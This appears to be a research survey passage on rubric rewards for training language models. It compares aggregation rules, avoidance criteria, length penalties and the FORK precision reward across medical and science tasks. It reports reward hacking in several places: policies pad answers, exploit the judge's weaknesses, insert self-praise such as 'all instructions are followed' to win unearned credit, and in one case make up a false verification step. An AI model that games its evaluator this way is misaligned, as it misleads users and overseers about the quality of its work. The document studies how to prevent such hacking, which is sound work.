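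Partial credit worked as well as strict conjunction, so the strictness doesn't seem to be what helps. A single group also worked as well, although in about two-thirds of the sets of answers that GRPO compared, every answer then received the same reward. Under all of these rewards, no criterion earns points by itself.

The edit test also suggests that grouping works differently here than in the fever example. With verbatim groups, naming an item no longer raised the score (−0.3), but deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 0.8 points, compared with 2.2 under ProRubric. Grouping seems to help mainly by removing the reward for easy additions, and it hardly increases the penalty for missing the main decision. One likely reason is that the base model's answers seldom completed the group containing the key advice, so deleting that advice removed little credit.

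Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, also tested rewards that differ only in how they combine the verdicts. They marked which criteria depend on others. Suppose an answer cites evidence, worth 5 points, for a claim that turns out to be false. A weighted sum still awards all 5 points, while a strict gate awards none. Their method, GEAR, awards a fraction of the points based on how strong the dependency is. For a strong prerequisite, as in this example, that fraction is 20%, or 1 point.

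On 500 HealthBench questions, a policy trained with GEAR scored 62.9, compared with 56.7 for the weighted sum and 54.6 for the strict gate. Lv and colleagues suggest that a strict gate removes credit an answer deserves when the judge wrongly rejects a prerequisite. Their gate uses separate verdicts and enforces every failure, whereas a judge that assesses a whole group can be lenient. That may be why strict gating did worse than the sum in their study while verbatim grouping did better in the clinical one. Their scores only measure how well answers satisfy a rubric, so we can't tell from them whether GEAR would preserve appropriateness.

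*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher gate for questions about images, setting the whole reward to zero if an answer failed any essential criterion. The resulting policies scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than policies trained only on exact answers. The paper also changed several other parts of the reward, so the gate's share of this gain is unknown.

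In medicine, imitation worked better than training on any of these rewards. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on answers released with RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score, and appropriateness rose to 66.3. HealthBench coverage was about the same as with ProRubric. Choosing answers by rubric score was therefore not harmful in itself. But several models wrote the candidate answers, so the policy may have improved because it learned from stronger models' answers. Imitation also lowered the MedQA score by 5.7 points.

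### Whether length is the cause

The researchers call length "the vehicle, not the cause". Their main evidence is that halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about one point. The partial-credit run also supports them, because it shows that the reward affects appropriateness even when length is similar. Its answers were nearly as long as those from the weighted-sum run, but their appropriateness was 10 points higher.

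The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the base model's, so this control can't show what would happen at the original length. Every run using the rubric judge's reward, including the ordinary weighted-sum run, also had a length penalty that began at 4,096 tokens and grew to 0.5 at 8,192. An English answer of 11,700 characters is probably under 3,000 tokens, so the penalty affected only the longest answers, but it may still have kept the average length from rising further.

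In another comparison, both policies wrote new answers of at most 2,048 tokens, and a rubric-free judge preferred ProRubric's answers in 83% of decided medical pairs. The weighted-sum policy's answers tended to be longer, so the cap probably cut off more of them, which would have favoured ProRubric.

The best evidence on length comes from runs with a KL penalty, the usual way to limit how far a model drifts from its base model. A higher KL weight allows less drift.

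| KL weight | Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| 0.005 | Weighted sum | 25.8 | 28.8 | 12,700 |
| 0.01 | Weighted sum | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| 0.04 | Weighted sum | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| 0 | ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| 0.005 | ProRubric | 36.9 | 30.2 | 9,100 |
| 0.01 | ProRubric | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
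| 0.04 | ProRubric | 53.6 | 28.4 | 3,300 |

The researchers conclude that the KL penalty restores appropriateness only by stopping the policy from learning. That conclusion fits the weighted sum fairly well, since coverage at the highest KL weight ended less than two points above the base model's. It doesn't fit ProRubric. When the KL weight rose from 0.005 to 0.01, the average answer shrank by nearly half and appropriateness rose by 11 points, but coverage stayed at about 30, almost four points above the base model's.

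The three runs that came within about six points of the base model's appropriateness all had average answers under 5,000 characters. The KL penalty limits every kind of change, so these runs don't isolate the effect of length, but they do make it hard to dismiss. A reasonable reading is that changing the aggregation recovers about a third of the lost appropriateness, and that the amount of added material accounts for much of the remaining loss.

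ProRubric still rewards added material because it sums the rewards for completed groups. The researchers give this as the reason the policy remains below its base model. They added correct material that no criterion required to 35 medical answers, in amounts set by a common budget. This raised the weighted-sum reward by 41.4 points and the ProRubric reward by 48.8.

Whether the higher coverage is worth the extra reading depends on how much one values brevity. HealthBench Professional, a related test, deducts 2.94 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000, according to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). At that rate, coverage would be about 24 for the base model, 12 for ProRubric and 4 for the weighted-sum policy. These figures are only a rough guide because the rate comes from a test with different conversations.

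### How closely the judge follows physicians

DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigned all the appropriateness scores so far. The researchers compared its judgments with physicians' on 29,511 answer-criterion pairs. Its macro-F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician and 0.71 for GPT-4.1. It matched physicians on emergency referrals (both 0.65) and was furthest below them on complex responses (0.45 versus 0.57).

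Physicians often disagree about these criteria, which may explain why the physician average is only 0.65. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians split on 22.5% of the same cases, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. A single verdict by the judge is therefore weak evidence, although random errors should largely cancel over the 3,140 cases behind each score.

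The same judge scores every method, which the researchers argue makes the comparison fair. That holds only if the judge's errors don't depend on how an answer is written. HealthBench's physician labels predate these policies, so they can't show how physicians would rate answers of 11,700 characters.

The size of the fall does depend on the judge.

| Judge | Base model | Weighted sum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
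| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | −28.1 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | −19.3 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | −8.2 |

The fall was by far the smallest when the judge was Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. The share of consensus criteria that Doubao-lite passed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected rose from 27.5% before training to about 45% after. The policy may have learned to exploit that family's weaknesses, as policies did under GPT-4o-mini. The researchers varied the evaluation judge but not the training judge, so they can't tell how much of the fall comes from judge error.

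The judges also disagree about ProRubric when they compare answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's medical answers to the base model's in 67% of decided comparisons, even though it scored them much lower on appropriateness. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the base model's answers in 80%.

### Science, dialogue and writing

No physician-written criteria exist for the other domains, so the researchers used four general ones. These require an answer to address the main request first, suit the user's situation, contain only useful material without repetition, and separate supported claims from uncertain ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied them to answers to 200 prompts per domain. The last two columns show the results of repeating the edit test with the weighted-sum reward.

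| Domain | Base model | Change, weighted sum | Change, ProRubric | Naming an item | Adding substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Both kinds of addition raise the reward most in medicine, which also has the largest fall. In science, where criteria ask for things like a derivation, naming a term earns no reward, and the researchers attribute the decline to unrequested but genuine explanation. The size of the reward doesn't predict the results in the other domains. Science answers gain less than dialogue answers from both kinds of addition but fell further, and writing answers gain almost as much as medical answers from added substance but improved. The researchers don't explain the improvement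 in writing. Perhaps a request for a story or an essay leaves more room for useful length.

The rubrics also differ between domains. Science questions have 7.5 criteria on average, some with negative weights, while questions in the other domains have 27 to 32 positively weighted ones. Four domains are too few to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the rubric.

The general criteria help explain why rubric-free judges split over science. Among the trained policy's answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred, at most 1% passed the criterion on useful material and repetition, compared with 35% to 42% of the base model's answers. The trained policy also covered more of the rubric on ResearchQA, a science benchmark, raising its score from 51.8 to 62.9. DeepSeek-V4-Pro evidently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the padding, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. In dialogue, both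 judges preferred the trained policy even though its score on the four criteria fell, again mostly because of the criterion on useful material. A lower score on that criterion means a less focused answer, which some judges still prefer if it is more complete.

Changing only the aggregation worked about as well in dialogue as in medicine. In science, grouping the criteria verbatim or using one overall rating recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Rewriting each criterion in ProRubric's style but keeping the sum also recovered little, so the benefit in science seems to need both new wording and grouping. ProRubric scores slightly lower than the weighted sum on ResearchQA, at 61.1 against 62.9, because that benchmark rewards exhaustive lists.

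### Missing criteria or compensation

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to faults that the rubric leaves out. The best evidence that compensation is a separate cause is that verbatim grouping recovered 8.9 points in medicine without adding any criteria. If omitted faults were the whole explanation, combining the same criteria differently should not have helped.

The result for one overall rating is less informative, even though it recovered more. A judge that rates the whole answer can deduct points for faults the rubric doesn't cover. In the edit test, adding a needless test to an answer lowered the overall rating by 4.5 points but raised the weighted sum by 0.3. The researchers note that no criterion forbids such a test. The overall rating may therefore have helped by supplying missing criteria as well as by preventing compensation.

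There is also direct evidence that missing criteria are part of the problem. Adding one general criterion on appropriateness, while keeping the weighted sum, raised the score from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as verbatim grouping did. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria and reducing the weight of less useful ones did not help, with a score of 25.3. Reweighting should have made a missed decision harder to offset, so this result is evidence against the simplest version of the compensation argument.

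The two explanations also overlap, because a rubric can include the same conditions that an aggregation rule would enforce. When Lv and colleagues wrote the prerequisites into each criterion but kept the weighted sum, the average score across three benchmarks and two models rose from 66.5 to 70.2. Enforcing the same prerequisites with GEAR raised it to 73.3. Rewriting the criteria could therefore fix about half of what looked like an aggregation problem.

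## Adding avoidance criteria: how much of the gap they close

The obvious fix for a rubric that rewards content but rarely penalizes faults is to add criteria that penalize more faults. Mahmoud and colleagues list this among their next steps but did not try it. Other groups have added avoidance criteria, removed them or changed their weight. In the best-controlled test, on medical questions, adding one criterion recovered about 29% of the appropriateness lost under a weighted sum. Several weaker interventions recovered little or nothing.

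### Two criteria against self-praise

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes RIFL, a method used to train Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. A model writes a rubric for each prompt, and a judge fine-tuned on human verdicts checks the answer against it. The reward is 1 if the answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise.

In early runs, the policy began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" or calling its own answer perfect, and the judge gave these answers credit they didn't deserve. The researchers then added the same two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean answer without odd artifacts such as a long self-evaluation. The other requires a complete last sentence, which penalises answers that run into the length limit.

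The paper illustrates the effect with a request for number jokes for a kindergarten class. Without the two criteria, the policy followed most jokes with a note on the requirements they met, praised the set as a whole, revised one joke, reprinted everything more than once and ran out of space in the middle of a joke. With the criteria, it wrote five jokes and stopped. He and colleagues say the criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments. But they describe the comparison as qualitative and report no artifact counts with and without the criteria, so the size of the effect is unknown.

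RIFL is also a favourable case for avoidance criteria. A judge can spot self-praise without knowing the subject, and because the reward is all-or-nothing, an answer with even one artifact loses the whole reward.

The quality of the judge still matters. When He and colleagues used Maverick as the judge without fine-tuning it, the policy answered a request for a party invitation with several drafts and a running count of exclamation marks. The paper doesn't say whether that run included the two criteria, but if it did, the weaker judge failed to enforce them.

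Wang and colleagues, in *OPD Before RL*, found that policies trained on RubricHub also wrote answers that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. They flagged these answers and had a model regrade them, with instructions to quote supporting text for each criterion and give no credit for the claims alone. This method needs no new criterion, but it covers only this kind of fault.

### Removing pitfall criteria

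Gunjal and colleagues tested the effect of avoidance criteria by removing them from the rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, using rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers, and scored the policies on 1,000 other prompts.

| Rubric used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |
| All criteria except pitfalls | 37.2% |
| All criteria | 37.2% |
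| All criteria, without importance labels | 38.8% |

The pitfall criteria made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writing a rubric can't easily foresee which mistakes a policy will make, so the pitfall criteria it writes may be too vague or irrelevant to penalise much.

Their medical training collection suggests another reason. Pitfalls make up 13.1% of its criteria, about one per question, but some penalise omissions and so work as presence criteria. One, for a patient with dangerously acidic blood, begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". Because meeting a pitfall criterion adds to the reward, a judge that took this wording literally would reward the policy for leaving the warning out.

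HealthBench is also poorly suited to this question. Presence criteria make up about three-quarters of its weight, so a policy that learned to write more focused answers could improve without gaining many points. The result shows that adding these pitfall criteria didn't raise the HealthBench score, but they may still have improved the answers.

In the same paper, a policy trained only on a short, fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness and correctness, scored below the policies trained on prompt-specific rubrics. General criteria may help when added to a rubric, but they didn't work as a replacement for one.

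### One general criterion added to every medical rubric

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* appended one fixed criterion to every medical rubric. The criterion requires the response to answer what the user asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The paper trained three seeds with each of three rewards. The last two columns give the share of the original loss that each policy recovered.

| Reward | Appropriateness without it | Appropriateness with it | Recovered without it | Recovered with it |
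|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 | 0% | 29% |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 | 38% | 61% |
| One overall rating | 36.7 | 44.1 | 38% | 64% |

The base model scores 54.1, so training on the weighted sum cost 54.1 − 26.0 = 28.1 points. The recovered shares follow from that:

Weighted sum with the criterion: (34.2 − 26.0) / 28.1 = 29%

ProRubric with the criterion: (43.1 − 26.0) / 28.1 = 61%

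ProRubric's grouped and rewritten criteria recover 38% of the gap on their own, and the new criterion adds about 22 percentage points to bring the total to 61%. The new criterion raises appropriateness by a similar amount under all three rewards, between 6 and 8 points, which suggests that it fixes a different part of the problem than the change in aggregation does. Adding it didn't lower coverage, which went from 32.1 to 33.7 under the weighted sum and from 35.0 to 35.3 under ProRubric.

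These figures are based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores. The recovered shares are smaller under GPT-5.6-luna's scores, at 19% for the weighted sum and 42% for ProRubric, both with the criterion.

The criterion looks stronger in this test than an ordinary avoidance criterion would, for two reasons. First, only the part about scope is clearly about leaving things out, while the other parts require an answer to address the question and suit the user. Second, the researchers say it requires nearly what the physicians' consensus criteria check, so they don't count it as part of ProRubric. The physician criteria were supposed to be independent of training, but a policy trained with this criterion has in effect been trained on a paraphrase of them.

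The other is its weight. The researchers divided each rubric's total weight T by K, the number of groups ProRubric makes from it, and gave the new criterion the result. Its share of the enlarged rubric is therefore

(T/K) / (T + T/K) = 1 / (K + 1)

With two to five groups, the new criterion makes up between a sixth and a third of the new total weight. The rubric for the patient with pain after a car accident has a total weight of 233 and four groups, so the new criterion weighs about 58, or 20% of the new total. The four original criteria that the paper quotes weigh between 7 and 10. By comparison, criteria on correctness held 3.6% of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied. Even with the new criterion weighted unusually heavily, 71% of the loss under the sum remained.

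### What the judge penalised

The researchers also edited the base model's answers and recorded how often the training judge said they failed the new criterion.

| Edit | Answers judged to fail |
|---|---|
| None | 54.0% |
| Paraphrase without changing the content | 56.3% |
| Delete the key sentence | 57.1% |
| Insert a mildly inappropriate recommendation | 80.5% |
| Add terms from the rubric | 81.7% |

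They conclude that the criterion penalizes length rather than errors. It may be more accurate to say that the judge reacts to added text. Bad advice and stray rubric terms raised the failure rate by about the same amount, and deleting the key sentence changed it little more than a paraphrase did. An answer that omits the main decision would therefore lose almost nothing on a criterion meant to protect that decision.

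The total reward shows the same pattern. With the new criterion in the weighted sum, adding a needless high-risk test lowered the reward by 4.6 points out of 100, compared with a 0.3-point increase before. Deleting the key advice lowered the reward by only 0.5 points. Naming an item without discussing it still raised the reward, by 3.0 points instead of 7.3. It lowered the reward only when the researchers combined the criterion with ProRubric, and then by 3.9 points.

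Answers were still long with the criterion added. Under the weighted sum, it reduced their average length from 11,700 to 10,600 characters (9%), about as much as Ryu and colleagues' two general criteria did.

A rough calculation shows why the effect on length is so small. Correct material that nobody asked for raised the original weighted sum by 22.7 points. If the new criterion has 20% of the weight, the other criteria shrink to 80%, and the same material adds about 18 points. The base model's answers already fail the new criterion 54% of the time, so even if the extra material made failure certain, it would lower the average score by only 46% of 20 points, or about 9, and adding it would still raise the score overall. The gain and loss are roughly equal, at about 15 points each, only if the criterion has a third of the weight, the largest share in the experiment.

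### Failure clauses

Removing ProRubric's failure clauses, which set the conditions for withholding a group's credit, lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5. This 2.3-point drop is about 8% of the original loss. Appropriateness fell in every seed, by between 0.9 and 4.0 points. The procedure deleted only sentences with explicit failure wording and left some conditions in place, so the full effect could be larger.

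Many of these conditions aren't avoidance criteria, because they describe omissions, which an answer avoids by saying more. Of the ten conditions in the four clauses for the car accident, six are omissions, such as leaving out a CT scan of both painful regions or ending without a summary. The other four concern what the answer says, such as giving a definite diagnosis or using unexplained jargon. None of the ten is a general condition against false statements or unnecessary material.

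### A reweighted rubric and science pitfalls

In another run with the weighted sum, the researchers kept the wording of every criterion and changed the weights. They tripled the weights of critical criteria, set those of formatting items and duplicates to zero, and gave criteria about needless tests a weight of −1. Appropriateness was 25.3, compared with 26.0 for the original weights, and answers grew slightly longer.

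This was a very weak test of penalties. Only 2.6% of the criteria became penalties, less than one per rubric. In the car-accident rubric the average criterion weighs about 7, so meeting one more ordinary criterion would offset about seven such penalties. The run can't show what a substantial penalty for needless tests would do.

Training for the science policies included penalties from the start, because it used the science rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues had released, in which 14.5% of the criteria are pitfalls. Appropriateness still fell by 11.2 points. The published example, on whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, shows how small the penalty for a pitfall can be. Wrongly applying a rule for ionic compounds loses 1 point, while an optional criterion gives 2 points for additional examples or an explanation of how solvents work, so a policy that does both still gains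 1 point.

That pitfall is also worded confusingly, because it says the answer "must not" make the mistake but has a negative weight. Under the training judge's instructions, a criterion with a negative weight describes undesirable behaviour, and the judge should return true if that behaviour is present. A judge that read the pitfall literally would return true for a correct answer and so deduct a point from it.

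Appropriateness fell more in medicine, where the rubrics had no negative weights, than in the other domain, but the two domains differ in too many other ways to attribute the smaller drop to the pitfall criteria.

### Faults are harder to list than contents

According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the basic reason rubrics contain so few avoidance criteria is that a writer can list the facts, warnings and formatting a good answer should contain, but there are far more ways for an answer to be misleading, bloated, off the point or subtly false. For the patient with iron tablets, ten items cover most of what a good answer needs, but ten would not be enough to cover the false things a model might say about iron.

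A rubric writer can respond with a specific criterion or a general one. Specific criteria are easier to judge but cover only the faults that someone thought of. RIFL's criterion on self-evaluation worked because the researchers had already seen the policy evaluate itself. The pitfall criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards* were guesses made before training and had no measurable effect. *DR Tulu*, a system for training research assistants, generates new negative rules when it detects hacks during training, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods.

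A general criterion, such as the one on scope, covers faults nobody foresaw, but the judge has to decide what counts as a fault in each answer. The criterion also stays the same throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* notes that many rubric criteria are generic templates scored again at every step. A fixed avoidance criterion is one such template, and over thousands of attempts a policy can find a version of the fault that the judge doesn't penalize.

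### Deductions that a policy can earn back

In a weighted sum, an avoidance criterion is one more item with a price. Several methods therefore use a veto, which sets the whole reward to zero if an answer has a particular fault. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary rubric score by the verdict on each anti-hacking criterion, 1 if the answer complies and 0 if it doesn't:

R = rubric score × product of the verdicts on the anti-hacking criteria

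Suppose a rubric has ten presence criteria and one avoidance criterion, all with a weight of 1. A careful answer meets five of the presence criteria and avoids the fault named in the avoidance criterion. A longer answer meets seven but has the fault.

| Rule | Careful answer | Longer answer with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 6/11 = 0.55 | 7/11 = 0.64 |
| Veto | 0.55 | 0 |
| All-or-nothing, as in RIFL | 0 | 0 |

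The faulty answer scores higher than the other under the sum and lower under the veto. The all-or-nothing rule also prevents the fault from being offset, but here it gives both answers zero, so comparing them would provide no training signal for GRPO.

*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a veto when scoring answers to questions about images. A confirmed pitfall removes the credit for both the final answer and the rubric. The resulting policies did better than policies trained on final answers alone, but the method also changes how credit is spread over the tokens of an answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the veto. Yu and colleagues use a veto for faults that are easy to recognise, such as repetition loops and mixing languages.

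The clinical study contains some evidence that compensation isn't the whole problem. Its researchers grouped the science criteria verbatim, so a group earned no credit if any of its pitfalls occurred, whatever optional details the answer included. Grouping still recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost in science. This may be because the pitfalls name particular scientific mistakes, whereas the trained answers mostly failed by being padded and poorly matched to the user's situation.

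### False alarms

A veto is only as reliable as the judge's verdicts. In the clinical study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the cases in which the training judge had failed an answer on the appended criterion. It found 52.0% of those verdicts unwarranted for the base model's answers, and 67.3% for versions that differed only in added detail.

If the sample is representative, the judge failed 54% of the base model's answers, but only about 26% deserved to fail. As a veto, the same criterion would have wrongly given more than a quarter of the base model's answers a score of zero. The reviewer is also a language model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

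The versions with added detail appear to be the ones with added rubric terms, which the judge failed 81.7% of the time. If so, about 27% should have failed, almost the same share as before the edit, and nearly all of the increase came from false alarms. These may still have helped, because false alarms that occur mostly when an answer contains extra detail penalize length, rather than only adding noise as random ones would. This bias could account for part of the gain from 26.0 to 34.2, in which case a more accurate judge might have produced a smaller gain.

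Avoidance criteria are also easy to word too broadly. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a criterion requiring a poem to avoid alliteration, under which the judge failed a poem for the words "his heart". The writers had to specify the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds before the judge's verdict matched theirs. They check each criterion by editing an answer so that the correct verdict changes, then confirming that the judge's verdict changes too.

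### Short or evasive answers

A strong enough penalty can teach a policy to say very little, as happened in the factual-writing experiment. The appended clinical criterion, which carried at most a third of the weight, did not have this effect. Coverage held steady, and the answers were still more than three times as long as the base model's.

*RLVP* (2026) sets out conditions for avoiding this problem in agents, models that act by issuing commands. The penalty should apply to a concrete, verifiable action, and task success should remain the main source of reward. The policy should earn credit for the acceptable alternative, which it should be able to find early in training but not easily fake. In a test with five seeds, penalties that met these conditions reduced destructive actions sixfold compared with rewarding only the outcome. The agent also issued more productive commands, so it hadn't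 simply become passive.

Self-praise in a written answer fits these conditions fairly well, because the policy can leave it out without losing anything of value. False statements fit them badly, because a judge often can't verify claims reliably and a small model may not be able to distinguish its false claims from its true ones. The easiest way for the model to comply is to make fewer claims of both kinds.

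### The missing test of how much is enough

None of these experiments raised the weight on avoidance criteria in steps while keeping everything else fixed. Mehta and colleagues give a reward formula that would make this easy:

R = share of required criteria met + α × share of bonus criteria met − β × share of penalty criteria violated

The number β sets the total weight of the penalties, however many there are. The formula deducts for violations rather than giving credit for avoiding them. This choice makes no difference under GRPO, as with the two formulas for scoring the burn answer.

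In their instruction-following run, Mehta and colleagues treated every criterion as required and set both α and β to zero. They leave broader study of such asymmetric rewards to future work. The appended clinical criterion comes closest to a test of different weights, since its share of the total weight varied from a sixth to a third. But that share depended on the number of groups in each rubric, and every policy trained on a mixture of shares.

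## Rewarding precision and charging for length

An avoidance criterion stops deterring padding once an answer has failed it. Researchers have tried two remedies that keep penalizing padding as the answer grows. A precision reward depends on the share of sentences that belong in the answer, while a length penalty subtracts points for extra text regardless of its content.

### How the precision reward works

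The ordinary rubric reward measures only coverage, which Ryu and colleagues call recall. Their own reward, FORK, adds a measure of precision.

A model first splits the answer into units of about one sentence and drops greetings, headings and transitions. The training judge checks the answer against the rubric as usual, then lists the sentences responsible for each criterion the answer meets. The sentences listed for a criterion share one credit equally. The judge sets a credit threshold for the answer, and any sentence below it counts as unnecessary. In the same step, the judge discards sentences that repeat an earlier one. A separate check decides whether each sentence is factually correct.

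precision = sentences that are both necessary and correct / all sentences

reward = (1 + β²) × precision × coverage / (β² × precision + coverage)

With β = 1, precision and coverage count equally. A higher β gives coverage more weight.

Take the iron-tablet question again, with its ten criteria of equal weight, and suppose the judge sets the threshold at 0.40.

| Sentence | Credit | Correct | Counts |
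|---|---|---|---|
| Take the tablets on an empty stomach. | 1.00 | yes | yes |
| Orange juice helps your body absorb the iron. | 1.00 | yes | yes |
| The tablets often cause constipation. | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| Many people on iron get constipated. | 0.50 | yes | no, a repeat |
| Lentils are rich in iron. | 0 | yes | no |
| Milk helps your body absorb the iron too. | 0 | no | no |

The answer meets three criteria, so its coverage is 0.30. Three of its six sentences count, so its precision is 0.50 and its reward is 0.38. Without the last three sentences, coverage stays at 0.30, precision rises to 1, and the reward rises to 0.46. A reward based on coverage alone would be 0.30 for both versions.

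The harmless sentence about lentils and the false one about milk lower the reward by the same amount, because both count as unnecessary. Correctness affects the reward only for sentences that serve a criterion.

### When another sentence still pays

A precision reward doesn't always favour the shorter answer. Suppose that h of an answer's n sentences are useful, and that each useful sentence meets one of M equally weighted criteria. With β = 1, the reward simplifies to

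reward = 2h / (n + M)

Adding a sentence raises the expected reward only if the chance that it is correct and meets a new criterion is above h / (n + M), which is half the current reward. For other values of β, the threshold is h / (n + β²M).

| Reward | Four sentences, all useful | Ten sentences, seven useful |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | above 0% | above 0% |
| β = 2 | 9% | 14% |
| β = 1.25 | 20% | 27% |
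| β = 1 | 29% | 35% |

In the original iron example, half of the added claims met a new criterion, so the ten-claim answer would still score higher, 0.70 to 0.57. If only one added claim in ten met a new criterion, β = 1 would keep the answer at four claims. The penalty for a useless sentence also shrinks as the answer grows, but never reaches zero.

The formula uses a harmonic mean because a simple average would let high precision compensate for missing content. A single correct sentence about the empty stomach has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.10. Its simple average is 0.55, but its FORK score is 0.18. When Ryu and colleagues trained with the simple average, precision rose by 2.1 points but coverage fell from 32.5% to 26.2%.

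### Results in medicine and science

Ryu and colleagues trained every policy the same way as their coverage-only baseline except for the reward, then evaluated the policies with GPT-5.4. These are the medical results.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Preferred to base model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
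| Coverage, two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Coverage, avoidance criteria reweighted | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Coverage, criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Preference over the base model's answer | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK kept about three-quarters of the coverage gain and more than doubled precision. With β = 1.25, coverage was 35.8%, the same as under the coverage reward, precision was 49.0%, and answers were about 4,400 characters long. The paper's abstract understates the improvement because it gives the original reward's win rate as 10.6%. The correct figure is 3.1%, and 10.6% is the win rate of the policy trained with extra criteria.

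The coverage-only run is an extreme baseline. Ryu and colleagues limited the context to 2,000 tokens, and 9,195 characters of English is close to that. Many of the run's answers probably continued until the limit cut them off.

Training on the judge's preference between the policy's answer and the base model's did almost as well as FORK in the rubric-free comparison. The high win rate is unsurprising because this reward is close to the test itself. The policy also gained much less coverage. Still, the result shows that a judge asked to weigh coverage, correctness and necessity together can restrain length without counting sentences.

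GPT-5.4 also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on the five qualities that Mahmoud and colleagues had used.

| Quality | Base model | Coverage only | FORK, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.83 | 5.34 | 5.73 |
| Factual correctness | 4.90 | 3.77 | 4.81 |
| Conciseness | 5.58 | 1.14 | 4.49 |
| Relevance | 5.95 | 4.05 | 5.87 |
| Safety | 5.46 | 4.98 | 6.06 |

FORK brought factual correctness back to about the base model's level but not above it. Since this rating counts errors and FORK's answers are longer than the base model's, FORK's policy may make slightly fewer errors per claim. Ryu and colleagues describe safety as the second-largest improvement over the best coverage-based policy, at 1.67 points, but the difference in their own ratings is 0.67 points, smaller than the improvements in conciseness, relevance and factual correctness.

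In science, FORK with β = 1.25 won 61.5% of comparisons with the base model, against 38.6% for the coverage reward, and its coverage was only one point lower. In one example, a user asks for the work done by a force field around a circle. Both policies correctly derive 2π, and the FORK policy stops there. The coverage-trained policy adds a "verification" step, which wrongly states that the field is conservative. That would make the work zero, so the policy explains the contradiction away and repeats 2π.

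### Comparison with stronger avoidance criteria

The reweighting baseline tests heavier weights for avoidance criteria, the remedy suggested by the iron example. While grading, the judge also sets a new weight for each avoidance criterion. It is told to make the penalty for a violation at least as large as what the answer could gain by meeting more presence criteria, and it may set weights several times the highest weight in the rubric.

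The judge sorts the criteria by their wording alone. "Correctly states that X" counts as presence because it requires a particular fact. A limit such as "only X" or "without Y" counts as avoidance. A criterion that both requires and forbids something counts as avoidance, even when it mostly requires content, so a policy can fail some avoidance criteria by leaving out required content.

Reweighting shortened answers by only 1% and slightly lowered precision. The paper doesn't give the resulting weights, so they may have been too small. But reweighting can only strengthen criteria that a rubric already has, and few RubricHub criteria concern general correctness or padding. A criterion's weight also matters only if the judge notices that an answer violates it.

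Adding two general criteria, on necessity and correctness, to the coverage reward lowered the share of the rubric's own avoidance criteria that the policy met from 37.2% to 34.0%. The base model met 40.4%. The policy trained with FORK at β = 1.25 met 42.9%, and it met almost as many presence criteria as the coverage-trained policy. Both FORK and the two general criteria assess necessity and correctness, so the difference probably comes from FORK judging each sentence instead of the whole answer.

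### What the precision judge gets wrong

It is hard to judge whether a sentence is necessary. Ryu and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority verdict of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 on 40 answers from the base model. The judge they chose correlated with that majority at 0.70 on factual correctness but only 0.53 on necessity, so they derive necessity from rubric credits. When they trained with a version of FORK that asked the judge whether each sentence was necessary, the win rate was 44.0% instead of 68.0%.

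Another test of the credit method removed sentences from answers, starting with those the method had labeled unnecessary. Coverage hardly fell until 40% of the sentences were gone. This is partly true by definition, since the method labels a sentence unnecessary when it contributes little to coverage. The test can't show whether a patient would have wanted the deleted sentences.

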